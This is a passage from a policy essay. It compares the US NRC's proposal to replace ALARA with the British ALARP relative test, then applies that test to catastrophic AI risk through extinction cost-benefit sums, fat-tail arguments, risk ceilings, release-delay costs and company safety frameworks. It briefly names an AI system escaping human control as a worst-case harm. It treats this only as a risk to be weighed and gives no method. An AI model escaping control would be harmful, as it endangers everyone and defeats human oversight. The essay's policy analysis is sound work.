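The United States is considering a bigger change. Its rules have long required nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to obey fixed dose limits and to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). On 1 July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to remove the ALARA requirement. The proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, appeared in the Federal Register two weeks later.

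The proposal responds to President Trump's May 2025 executive order. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order said that ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". The model is the standard assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both and consider fixed limits instead.

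The NRC largely declined to follow the president on the science. It found no alternative model ready for use and no agreed dose below which radiation is harmless. It cited an analysis concluding that any such threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, well below the 50 millisieverts a year that American workers are allowed to receive. Very small risks are hard to detect because about 20% of Americans already die of solid cancers. On the standard assumption that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to the risk, 10 millisieverts would raise that to 20.05%.

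The NRC objects to how people apply the duty. It says that "reasonable" has gradually lost its meaning, so that plants feel obliged to adopt any available way of reducing a dose, even a tiny one, "without a reasonable stopping point". Companies differ widely in what they will spend, and their benchmarks generally exceed the value that the NRC puts on avoiding a dose. Publishing that value was evidently not enough to limit their spending. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that it required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. The NRC says that this description is still correct, but it no longer thinks that clarifying the term would solve the problem.

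In place of ALARA, plants would have to take stronger precautions as doses rose past set levels. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) cites the NRC's examples of training at 1 millisievert a year and individual monitoring at 5. Between the thresholds and the limits, operators could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to prevent a dose or accept it. American operators could then reject a precaution if its cost was greater than its benefit, even if not grossly greater, and below some doses they would not have to compare the two.

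| | Existing rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's yearly limit | 50 mSv | 50 mSv, or up to 100 mSv in a year if the five-year total stays within 250 mSv |
| Public's yearly limit | 1 mSv | 1 mSv, with higher limits available case by case |
| Yearly dose to the public from routine releases | 0.1 mSv | 0.25 mSv, or more if the operator justifies it on cost, up to 1 mSv |
| Duty below the limits | As low as reasonably achievable | Set precautions at set doses |

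The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the limits were not changing and that the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The standard limits would stay the same, but the proposal also creates the exceptions in the table. The NRC estimates that the change for routine releases would raise the extra risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 cases per 100 people. The higher figure is about 1 in 80,000 per year of exposure, compared with 1 in 200,000 at the level ONR has proposed for its inspectors.

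### Supporters and critics

Specialists who support the change mostly think the principle was sound but badly applied. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called ALARA "a fair idea" that pushed companies into ever stricter precautions because people disagree about what is reasonable. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, also reports the view of Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who accepts that ALARA is imperfect but credits it with bringing doses down to very low levels. He objects that the NRC would stop trying to reduce small doses that its own model implies are harmful.

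Lyman's objection is especially strong in the United States because the limit for workers there, 50 millisieverts, is high. On the standard assumption, that dose carries a 1 in 400 chance of eventually dying of cancer, and 100 millisieverts carries a 1 in 200 chance. The British limit of 20 millisieverts corresponds to 1 in 1,000, which is also HSE's general tolerability limit for workers. American workers have therefore depended more on ALARA, which was meant to keep their doses far below the limit.

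Supporters can reply that abolishing a duty does not force anyone's dose up. The NRC expects existing programmes to satisfy the new rule without changes, so operators could keep them. But if they do, the benefits look small too. The NRC estimates that industry would save $9.5 million a year, which is only about $100,000 per reactor even if the country's 90-odd power reactors received all of it. Nuclear News quotes Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, who thinks the savings could easily disappear if workers demanded more pay for slightly higher doses. He considers the rule generally consistent with current science, but says the NRC overlooked important studies that support the linear model. Larger gains might come from new reactor designs, which Nieh hopes will move faster under clearer rules, but the savings estimate does not show how much faster.

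The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC took comments until 31 August and, according to McDermott, expected to finish its own rule within months. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing, whose members use radiation to inspect metal, reports complaints that the comment period was too short for such a large change (ASNT 2026). It also quotes an NRC official who said operators would still have to monitor and record their releases down to zero.

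Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the international commission that recommends radiation standards, supports moving to graded precautions but would give workers individual monitors at 1 millisievert a year instead of 5. She doubts that the NRC can sensibly allow 100 millisieverts in one year without tracking lifetime exposure, and worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. The NRC says it wants to remove subjectivity, but Martinez suspects that some of its changes only replace one kind with another. Her disagreement about monitoring is an example, because people who argued under ALARA about how much more to reduce a dose would argue under the new rule about where to put the threshold.

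## What happens to the test when the harm could be global?

British regulators apply the relative test to accidents that could kill dozens or hundreds of people, and apply it more strictly as the possible death toll rises. An AI system that escaped human control, or that helped someone release an engineered virus, could in the worst case kill billions. The test can still be calculated at that scale, but the result depends almost entirely on probabilities that nobody can measure.

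### Large accidents in British practice

HSE bases its limit for societal risk on a single point, the Canvey Island figure of a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people. HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, early guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, extends this point into a line on a frequency-number chart. The chart plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people against that number, with both scales logarithmic. The possible accidents at a site form a curve on the chart.

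The limit is a straight line with a slope of −1, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A parallel line 100 times lower marks the broadly acceptable level.

| Deaths in one event | Tolerability limit (yearly chance) | Broadly acceptable level (yearly chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
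| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 80 trillion |

HSE says the criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, so the last two rows are illustrative. Nobody could show that any activity met the limit in the bottom row. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives the example of an asteroid of a size that hits the Earth about once every 100 million years. If such an impact would kill everyone, this natural risk alone is 8,000 times the extended limit.

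The chart can still reveal risks that a limit on individual risk would miss. Suppose an AI project has a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk is then at HSE's broadly acceptable level, but the project's risk is 800,000 times the extended limit for societal risk. HSE tells inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately, and to require a measure if either makes it reasonably practicable. Where several sites threaten the same neighbourhood, the early guidance sets their combined limit at ten times the limit for one site. A regulator would have to decide how to divide one global limit among several AI developers.

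Frequency multiplied by deaths is 0.01 a year at every point on the line, so large accidents get no extra weight beyond their death toll. But HSE believes that society minds one accident that kills 10 people more than 10 accidents that kill one person each, and it accounts for this extra aversion in the disproportion factor. HSE also notes that estimates are usually least certain for rare and severe events, and that a higher factor partly compensates for errors.

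### The formula at the scale of extinction

The usual formula gives very large sums when the harm is human extinction. Take a world population of 8 billion, a value of preventing a fatality of £2 million and a disproportion factor of 10. These are round figures for illustration, and HSE did not design its method for this purpose. The most that a developer might have to spend is:

reduction in probability × 8 billion × £2 million × 10

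| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Benefit | Maximum spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | £1.6 million | £16 million |
| 1 in a billion | £16 million | £160 million |
| 1 in a million | £16 billion | £160 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | £160 billion | £1.6 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | £16 trillion | £160 trillion |

The total in the last row is £20,000 for every person alive, which is more than most people earn in a year. The amount people would pay to avoid small risks is a poor guide once the total exceeds what they have.

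Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion. One expert puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at 10%, and another puts it at 1 in a million. They agree that the measure would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. On the first expert's figures, it cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the developer would have to adopt it even if it cost £1.6 trillion. On the second expert's figures, it cuts the probability by 1 in 10 billion, and the developer would not have to pay more than £16 million.

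The experts reach opposite verdicts although they agree about the cost, the value of a life, the disproportion factor and how well the measure works. A factor of 30 gives the same two verdicts as a factor of 1, because the measure costs less than 1% of its benefit on one estimate and 625 times its benefit on the other. The experts would also disagree about any other measure that achieves the same proportional reduction in risk and costs between £16 million and £1.6 trillion.

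Published estimates mostly differ by less than this. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an estimate below 1% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But "below 1%" could mean 0.9% or 1 in a million, and the formula gives very different answers for each.

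HSE's caution about severe and uncertain hazards could settle such a dispute. Its inspectors invoke the precautionary principle when serious harm is plausible, even if unlikely, and a cost-benefit analysis cannot confidently rule out a measure. The developer would then probably have to adopt the £1 billion measure unless it could discredit the first expert. But this rule favours the higher estimate, which would also justify a £1 trillion measure, so somebody still has to decide which estimates to take seriously.

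### Does ALARP ease the problem of infinite severity?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest that the relative test makes extreme harms easier to handle. A risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If deploying a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They say ALARP eases this problem because a developer might choose to deploy the model anyway if the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

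The test may avoid the estimate by asking only what the developer can still do. This reading fits an example elsewhere in the paper, about models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer cannot remove all the relevant facts from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to behave better, and adds further guardrails because that method is imperfect. To reduce the remaining risk, it trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. It then documents these steps and decides whether to accept the residual risk, without putting a price on extinction at any stage.

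A developer also does not need to know how severe a catastrophe would be to compare two measures against it. If one safeguard removes 2% of the danger and another removes 1% for the same price, the first is better value whether the catastrophe would kill thousands of people or everyone.

To stop adding safety measures, the developer has to show that the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If the severity of a catastrophe is infinite, any reduction in its probability has infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. Taken literally, infinite severity would therefore require the developer to adopt every measure that helped at all, including not deploying the system, which is the opposite of what Feakins and colleagues conclude. The developer can avoid this by giving the catastrophe a finite value, such as 8 billion lives at £2 million each,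 but then it needs to know how much the next measure would reduce the probability. The developer can therefore use the test to decide where to begin without that estimate, but not to decide when to stop.

Feakins and colleagues say that, as well as applying the test, regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate as part of risk management. If those groups agreed on a maximum, a developer whose system exceeded it could not justify deployment by showing that further safeguards were too expensive. Good practice cannot yet show when safeguards are sufficient, since the paper acknowledges that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

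### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Martin Weitzman of Harvard showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite even if the loss in each possible outcome is finite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

An expected loss is calculated by multiplying the damage from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the outcomes are ranked by severity, and each is ten times as damaging as the one before. If each is also 20 times less likely than the one before, it adds half as much to the sum, and the total approaches a finite number. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit.

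A probability distribution has a "fat tail" if probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we have little experience of a danger, because we can't learn much from a limited record about how often the worst events happen. He used 22 climate studies to make what he called a crude estimate that doubling greenhouse gases had about a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming, and about a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

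An analyst can remove the infinity by capping the loss, as the illustration above does with 8 billion lives at £2 million each. Weitzman replied that this still leaves "uncomfortably big numbers" that depend on where the analyst puts the cap. His own cap is something like the value of preventing a fatality, applied to the whole of civilisation or the natural world, and we have little idea what it should be. He concluded that fat tails call for more caution, but admitted that he did not know how much more and said people must judge this case by case. He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to climate change, though in 2009 he thought climate change more worrying.

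Weitzman's argument is a reason to distrust the relative test's arithmetic, but it does not support a fixed ceiling. He proposed no maximum probability, and he objected to ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. The same objection applies to dismissing a small chance of extinction because it falls below a figure like the broadly acceptable level.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, answered that the theorem holds only if the tails are very fat and the loss grows without limit. Under those assumptions, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of collision were 1 in 100 billion billion. Nordhaus pointed out that real societies tolerate a tiny chance of catastrophe when preventing it is ruinously expensive, which is close to the idea of gross disproportion.

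He also noted that the theorem does not include a policy choice. An infinite expected loss affects a decision only if the policy can change that loss. If nothing could deflect the largest asteroids, for instance, they would have no bearing on how much to spend deflecting smaller ones. This favours a relative test, under which only the difference a measure makes counts. The point is less reassuring about AI, because a developer can decide not to build a system and so may be able to affect even the worst outcomes.

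Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objected to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach destitution. If that value is limited, fat tails no longer imply that society should sacrifice nearly all its income, and a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its details.

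In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) looked for fat tails in three models that governments have used to estimate the damage from carbon emissions. In two of them the expected damage was finite. In the third it was infinite unless the model discounted the future heavily enough. They also examined 2,786 published estimates of the damage and could not reject the theorem. Climate economists have had decades to build these models and still disagree about whether the expected damage is finite. Analysts of AI catastrophe have much less evidence, so they can hardly assume that their own estimates of expected damage are reliable.

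### Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis support a ceiling?

A calculation with finite numbers can still settle a case if the measure passes on cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

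Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio is over 20. They count only American lives and place no value on future generations.

Their figure for the reduction in risk is a judgement. They imagine many worlds like ours and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every 1,000, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and by the same arithmetic that part pays for itself if it cuts the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is only 1 in a million would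 reject that spending, because even removing the risk entirely would not be worth the money.

Their policy is a relative test with a disproportion factor of 1. The government would fund every measure that passes and tolerate whatever risk remains. They reject a stricter policy that would treat the nonexistence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They argue that voters would not accept it because it could require extreme sacrifices, such as building self-sustaining underground colonies and cutting spending on medical care.

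Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. To calculate how much to spend, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction at the end of a decade. Jones also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. In this model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

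In 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, optimal spending on safety averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Lowering the estimate of initial risk from 1% to 0.1%, with the other assumptions unchanged, reduces optimal spending from about a sixth of output to zero.

This too is a relative test with a factor of 1, because spending stops when another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. The remaining 0.67% risk over the decade is equivalent to about 1 in 1,500 a year, nearly seven times HSE's limit for members of the public. The model does not include the option of abandoning the technology at that point, because Jones assumes that AI will be developed.

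Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider whether society should develop transformative AI at all. Under their main assumptions, which include economic growth of 30% a year, it should do so only if the immediate, one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The risk that remains at Jones's optimum is more than twice that ceiling. Because the ceiling comes from weighing costs against benefits, it would change with the estimate of what AI is worth. If nobody can halt development, they calculate that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on estimates of the risk as low as LeCun's, which they represent as 1%.

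Other ceilings do not come from such a calculation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has given the example of limiting each leading company to a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed at that ceiling for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, more than 1,000 times HSE's yearly limit for the public.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens if a regulator promises both a ceiling of roughly this size and a delay of no more than a year. In the paper's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without further safety research, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so with the permitted delay the company has at most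 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator that sets a ceiling still has to rely on uncertain estimates. But the ceiling changes who bears the consequences if research proves disappointing. The company then has to wait longer to release its model, whereas under a relative test the public bears more risk, because the company can more easily show that a less effective measure costs grossly more than it is worth.

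## Whose costs and benefits count when the value of AI is disputed?

When a developer holds back a model to make it safer, the developer loses sales, its customers wait longer for the model, and a competitor may get ahead. If British regulators treated an AI developer as they treat other companies, only the developer's own loss would count as a cost in the test. Whether that is right depends partly on how much good the model would have done, which people dispute.

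### What counts as a sacrifice

Asquith's formula includes money, time and trouble. Regulators count only the costs the dutyholder bears, including profit lost while a plant is shut. If the work lengthens a planned shutdown, ONR counts only the extra days. HSE also accepts continuing losses, such as those from a safeguard that permanently slows production.

Inability to pay does not excuse a company from taking a safety measure, and HSE explains that this rule puts all companies on an equal footing. Otherwise a struggling company could lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a rich one. However, ONR says that difficulty in finding the means to do the work can sometimes count as "time" or "trouble".

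Only an operator's own costs count, so the operator of a nuclear site cannot justify leaving out a safeguard by citing what a neighbouring site spends on controlling the danger, unless the same company owns both. Indirect effects on safety mostly don't count either. For example, a railway that raises its fares may push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous than trains. HSE says the railway need not consider this, because it controls only one of the many things that affect how people travel, and regards it as a question for the government.

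The calculation also leaves out the value of the activity itself. Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, but notes that regulators cannot consider this in individual decisions. In its October 2025 guide, ONR lists "defence of the realm" and "keeping the lights on" among the matters it believes it has no legal power to weigh. The government's planned reforms would change this.

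ONR can already consider some wider effects, but only after it has judged whether the company has met its duty. ONR's example is a delay at one site that increases the risk at another. Such effects may change how ONR responds to a breach, but the company is still in breach. A company that deliberately breaks the law to save money can expect tougher treatment.

### A three-month delay

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and three more months of security testing would cut the chance that it contributes to an accident killing 1,000 people from 2% to 1%. The delay would prevent 10 expected deaths, a benefit of £20 million if preventing each death is valued at a round £2 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer may refuse to delay only if delaying would cost more than £200 million.

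The testing itself costs £20 million. Each month, the model would bring in £100 million and cost £60 million to run, so the developer forgoes £40 million of profit for each month of delay.

| What goes on the cost side | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, and interest on profit that arrives later | £38 million | 1.9 | Yes |
| Testing and three months' lost profit | £140 million | 7 | Yes |
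| Testing and three months' lost revenue | £320 million | 16 | No |
| Testing, lost profit and everything users would have gained | £740 million | 37 | No |
| Testing, lost profit and what users would have gained compared with the old model | £170 million | 8.5 | Yes |
| Testing, lost profit and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 trillion to a rival | £1.14 billion | 57 | No |

HSE's method leads to one of the top two rows, depending on whether the developer loses the sales or only makes them later. For delayed sales, like those of oil left in the ground, only the interest counts. If the developer would sell the model for 18 months whenever it came out, the £120 million of profit arrives 18 months late, and at 10% a year the interest is £18 million. If a better model will replace this one on a fixed date, the developer loses three months of sales. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so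 a developer will often have a fair claim to the larger figure, but it should subtract any profit from selling its old model during the delay.

Lost revenue overstates the sacrifice because the developer saves the cost of running the model. The error matters here, since it changes the verdict.

Users' losses are much harder to measure. The table assumes that 10 million people would each get £20 a month more from the model than they pay for it, which comes to £600 million over three months. But most of them could keep using an older model. If the new one is worth only £1 a month more to them than the old one, their loss falls to £30 million, and the developer has to wait.

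The case for counting users is much stronger when the delay would lead to deaths. If doctors would have used the model to save 20 patients during those three months, more people would die because of the delay than it is expected to save. HSE does subtract any new risks that a precaution creates, but it expects companies to consider only risks they can control, and a developer may well have no control over the risks to a hospital's patients. A government would have good reason to count those patients even if the developer had no duty to.

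### Ground lost to a rival

In the table's last row, the developer says a three-month delay would add 1 in 1,000 to the chance of losing a £1 trillion market to a competitor. That expected loss alone is £1 billion, or 50 times the benefit of the testing. A government might make the same argument about losing economic or military power to another country, and the sums could be even larger.

Counting such losses can make almost any safety measure look disproportionate. Without the rival, the delay costs £140 million, which is £60 million below the point at which the developer could refuse. If the developer also counts a £1 trillion prize, the delay closes that gap by lowering its chance of winning by 1 in 17,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so an inspector could not show that the developer was wrong. A developer could use the same argument against any measure that takes time or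 money, however much danger it would remove.

If three developers each refuse to delay release for testing because the other two would overtake them, all three release untested models, even though none would have lost ground if they had all waited. A duty that applied to all three would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, much as HSE's level playing field prevents companies from competing by neglecting safety. But it would not apply to a developer in a country without such a duty.

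Competition can still cause harm, and a rule that ignored it could make people less safe. Suppose a careful developer waits, and its customers switch to a careless rival whose model is expected to cause four extra deaths. The delay then prevents a net six deaths instead of 10. This reduces the benefit to £12 million and the most the developer might have to spend to £120 million. Waiting would cost £140 million, so the developer could refuse. If an analyst instead added the four deaths to the cost at £2 million each, the cost would be £148 million against a maximum of £200 million, and the developer would have to wait. The rival's risk gets ten times the weight when it is subtracted from the benefit, because the disproportion factor multiplies the benefit but not the cost.

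HSE's railway example suggests that a company would not count the rival's risk in either place, because it controls its own model but not what its customers choose next. The situations are similar in that a safer service loses customers to a more dangerous one.

Counting strategic losses has a precedent. In a presentation on ALARP, the Ministry of Defence (MOD 2019) defined the cost of reducing a risk to include "the loss of defence capability". In a 2013 leaflet, the MOD likewise said that the burden of reducing a risk must be weighed against the "benefits and necessity" of the activity. It makes sense to count such losses, because keeping a submarine in port for safety work may leave the country less well defended.

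However, the ministry exists to provide defence, so a loss of capability is a sacrifice the ministry itself bears, and ministers answer to Parliament for the decision. An AI company that cites the national interest is claiming a loss that falls mostly on others, and it profits if the claim succeeds. If that loss counts, the government is better placed than the company to judge its size. Even then, officials would need some evidence that the particular delay would change the outcome.

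### Preventing a desirable activity

In negligence cases, where an injured person sues for compensation, English courts have long considered an activity's purpose. In *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), a bus hit a wartime ambulance whose left-hand steering wheel made it hard for the driver to signal. The Court of Appeal held that the ambulance driver had not been negligent, partly because the country needed such vehicles. Asquith, one of the judges, remarked that limiting every train to five miles an hour would prevent accidents but slow national life intolerably. His formula in *Edwards* three years later did not mention the activity's purpose.

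In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), a heavy jack injured a fireman because his crew had carried it on an unsuitable lorry while hurrying to free a trapped woman. The fireman lost his claim, but Lord Justice Denning said he would have won if he had worked for a commercial business and there had been no emergency, because making a profit is very different from saving life. By that reasoning, a developer could defend a risk more easily if its model helped doctors than if it wrote advertisements, though most frontier models can do both.

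The Compensation Act 2006 put a similar idea into statute but did not define a "desirable activity". Fingleton's recommendation 8 follows that Act's wording but would extend the idea beyond civil claims to the general duties of the 1974 Act, which regulators enforce through notices and criminal prosecutions.

The factor is fairly easy to apply to nuclear power because the government has already decided it wants more. Fingleton took that commitment as given. An inspector considering whether a precaution might stop a new reactor would not have to decide whether Britain needed the reactor, and could look up how much electricity it would produce. People who think the country should build wind farms instead can raise their objections with ministers.

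With AI, an inspector would first have to decide whether the activity to consider is AI research in general, this developer's next model, or the release of that model in March rather than June. A government may be enthusiastic about AI but have no view on the release date. Fingleton's wording also covers measures that would prevent an activity "to a particular extent, or in a particular way", so it would probably cover a measure that delayed the release by three months. The recommendation does not say how much weight this should carry.

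Ministers could help by naming uses of AI that they consider desirable, such as medical research. This would at least make elected politicians responsible for the judgement. But it would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, because a single release enables both the desirable uses and the dangerous ones.

### How much risk are AI's benefits worth?

Even a government that wanted to count every benefit would need some idea of how large they were. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster economic growth against a chance of human extinction. He published the final version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the main model, society chooses once whether to adopt advanced AI. If it does, either everyone dies immediately or AI permanently improves people's lives. Society should adopt AI if

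(1 − risk of extinction) × wellbeing with AI > wellbeing without AI

where wellbeing is added up over everyone's future, with later years counting for less. Without AI, Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year, as the American economy has for 150 years, and that people live for 100 years on average. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

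The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. In the table's "slowly" column, each doubling of a person's consumption adds about as much wellbeing as the previous doubling. In the "faster" column it adds half as much, and in the "fastest" column a quarter as much. The results for 10% growth, unlimited wealth and doubled lifespans are Jones's own. The other rows apply his formula to smaller benefits.

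| What AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk of extinction if money loses value slowly | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.1% a year | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Growth of 3% a year | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 2% a year, and lives 5% longer | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

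Jones finds the "slowly" column unappealing because, if its setting were slightly lower, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth. In the other columns, even unlimited wealth is worth only a few percentage points of risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money and lose everything if they die.

Longer lives justify much more risk than money does. Living 5% longer, with no extra growth, is worth a risk of about 2.5% in the "faster" column, compared with 1.5% for an extra percentage point of growth every year forever. Jones points out that extra years of life are measured in the same units as the years extinction would take away, so they do not lose value as people get richer.

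People who disagree about AI's benefits can therefore reach very different conclusions even if they agree about the danger. Someone who expects AI to add a tenth of a percentage point to growth should refuse a 1% chance of extinction in every column, while someone who expects it to double lifespans should accept that chance in every column. Evidence from the first few years of AI's use cannot settle this, because the gains in the model last forever. Jones chose 10% growth as a deliberately generous assumption. His medical examples are AI's use in protein folding, drug discovery and reading images, but none of these shows how much longer people will live.

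The disagreement has sources other than growth. Growiec and Prettner assumed three times as much growth as Jones did in the 10% case, but their ceiling of 0.28% is far below Jones's figures for that case.

The model concerns whether to adopt AI at all, and Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the technology is safer. His formula can also show how much a delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. With growth of 10% a year and the "faster" column's assumption, a three-month delay to the whole AI boom must lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If AI would also double lifespans, the threshold is about 0.16 points. These thresholds are far below the risks that the same assumptions would justify taking, because a short delay postpones the benefits but loses very little of them. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include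 pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Who pays and who is at risk

This kind of calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who gain may not be the people in danger. In the delay example, suppose the developer passes the full £140 million on to its 10 million users, and the accident could kill anyone in a region of 50 million people. Each user pays £14. Each person in the region is spared a 1 in 5 million chance of death, which is worth 40p at £2 million per life. If the people paying were also the people at risk, they would sensibly refuse to pay £14 for 40p worth of safety. If the people in the region do not use the model, they get nothing in return for the risk, and the case for a disproportion factor above 1 is strongest.

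A risk can be "tolerable" in HSE's sense even if some of the people who face it object. HSE looks to "existing democratic processes" for evidence of what society will accept. This is weaker consent than a patient gives before an operation. The neighbours of a British chemical plant can at least object to a planning application and vote against a government that ignores them, but someone in another country whom an AI model endangers can do neither.

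Even people who would all gain from AI would accept different amounts of risk. In a simpler model by Jones, each year of AI use brings 10% growth and a chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value at the "faster" rate, a person with average American consumption should accept a risk of up to 1.7% a year. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. Poor people have more to gain from growth, so a cautious policy chosen by rich countries might rule out a gamble that poor people would take.

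This argument depends on poor people benefiting from the growth. In Jones's model everyone's consumption rises at the same rate. If the gains went mainly to the developer's shareholders and to rich countries, the world's poor would face the same chance of extinction for little or no benefit, and would have good reason to refuse the risk.

Future generations cannot consent, and giving them more weight can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. In Jones's "faster" column, counting the future more heavily cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI brings unlimited wealth, because extinction destroys a longer future. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change in weighting raises it from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Part of this increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when fewer people die.

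Jones therefore gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and the future counts as much as the present. Doubling their lifespans from 100 years to 200 would then justify up to a 50% chance of extinction, since a 50% chance of twice as many years of life gives the same expected total. Many people alive today would refuse that gamble, but their consent is not part of the calculation.

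## Do AI companies and AI laws already use such a test?

The leading AI developers have not promised to take every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not require them to. Companies mostly promise to apply particular safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. They also promise to keep the remaining risk "acceptable", without saying how much risk that is. Some promises are relative, but these usually compare a company's model with rival models, not a safeguard's cost with its benefit.

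### Thresholds based on ability

OpenAI has two safety policies. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own method, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union.

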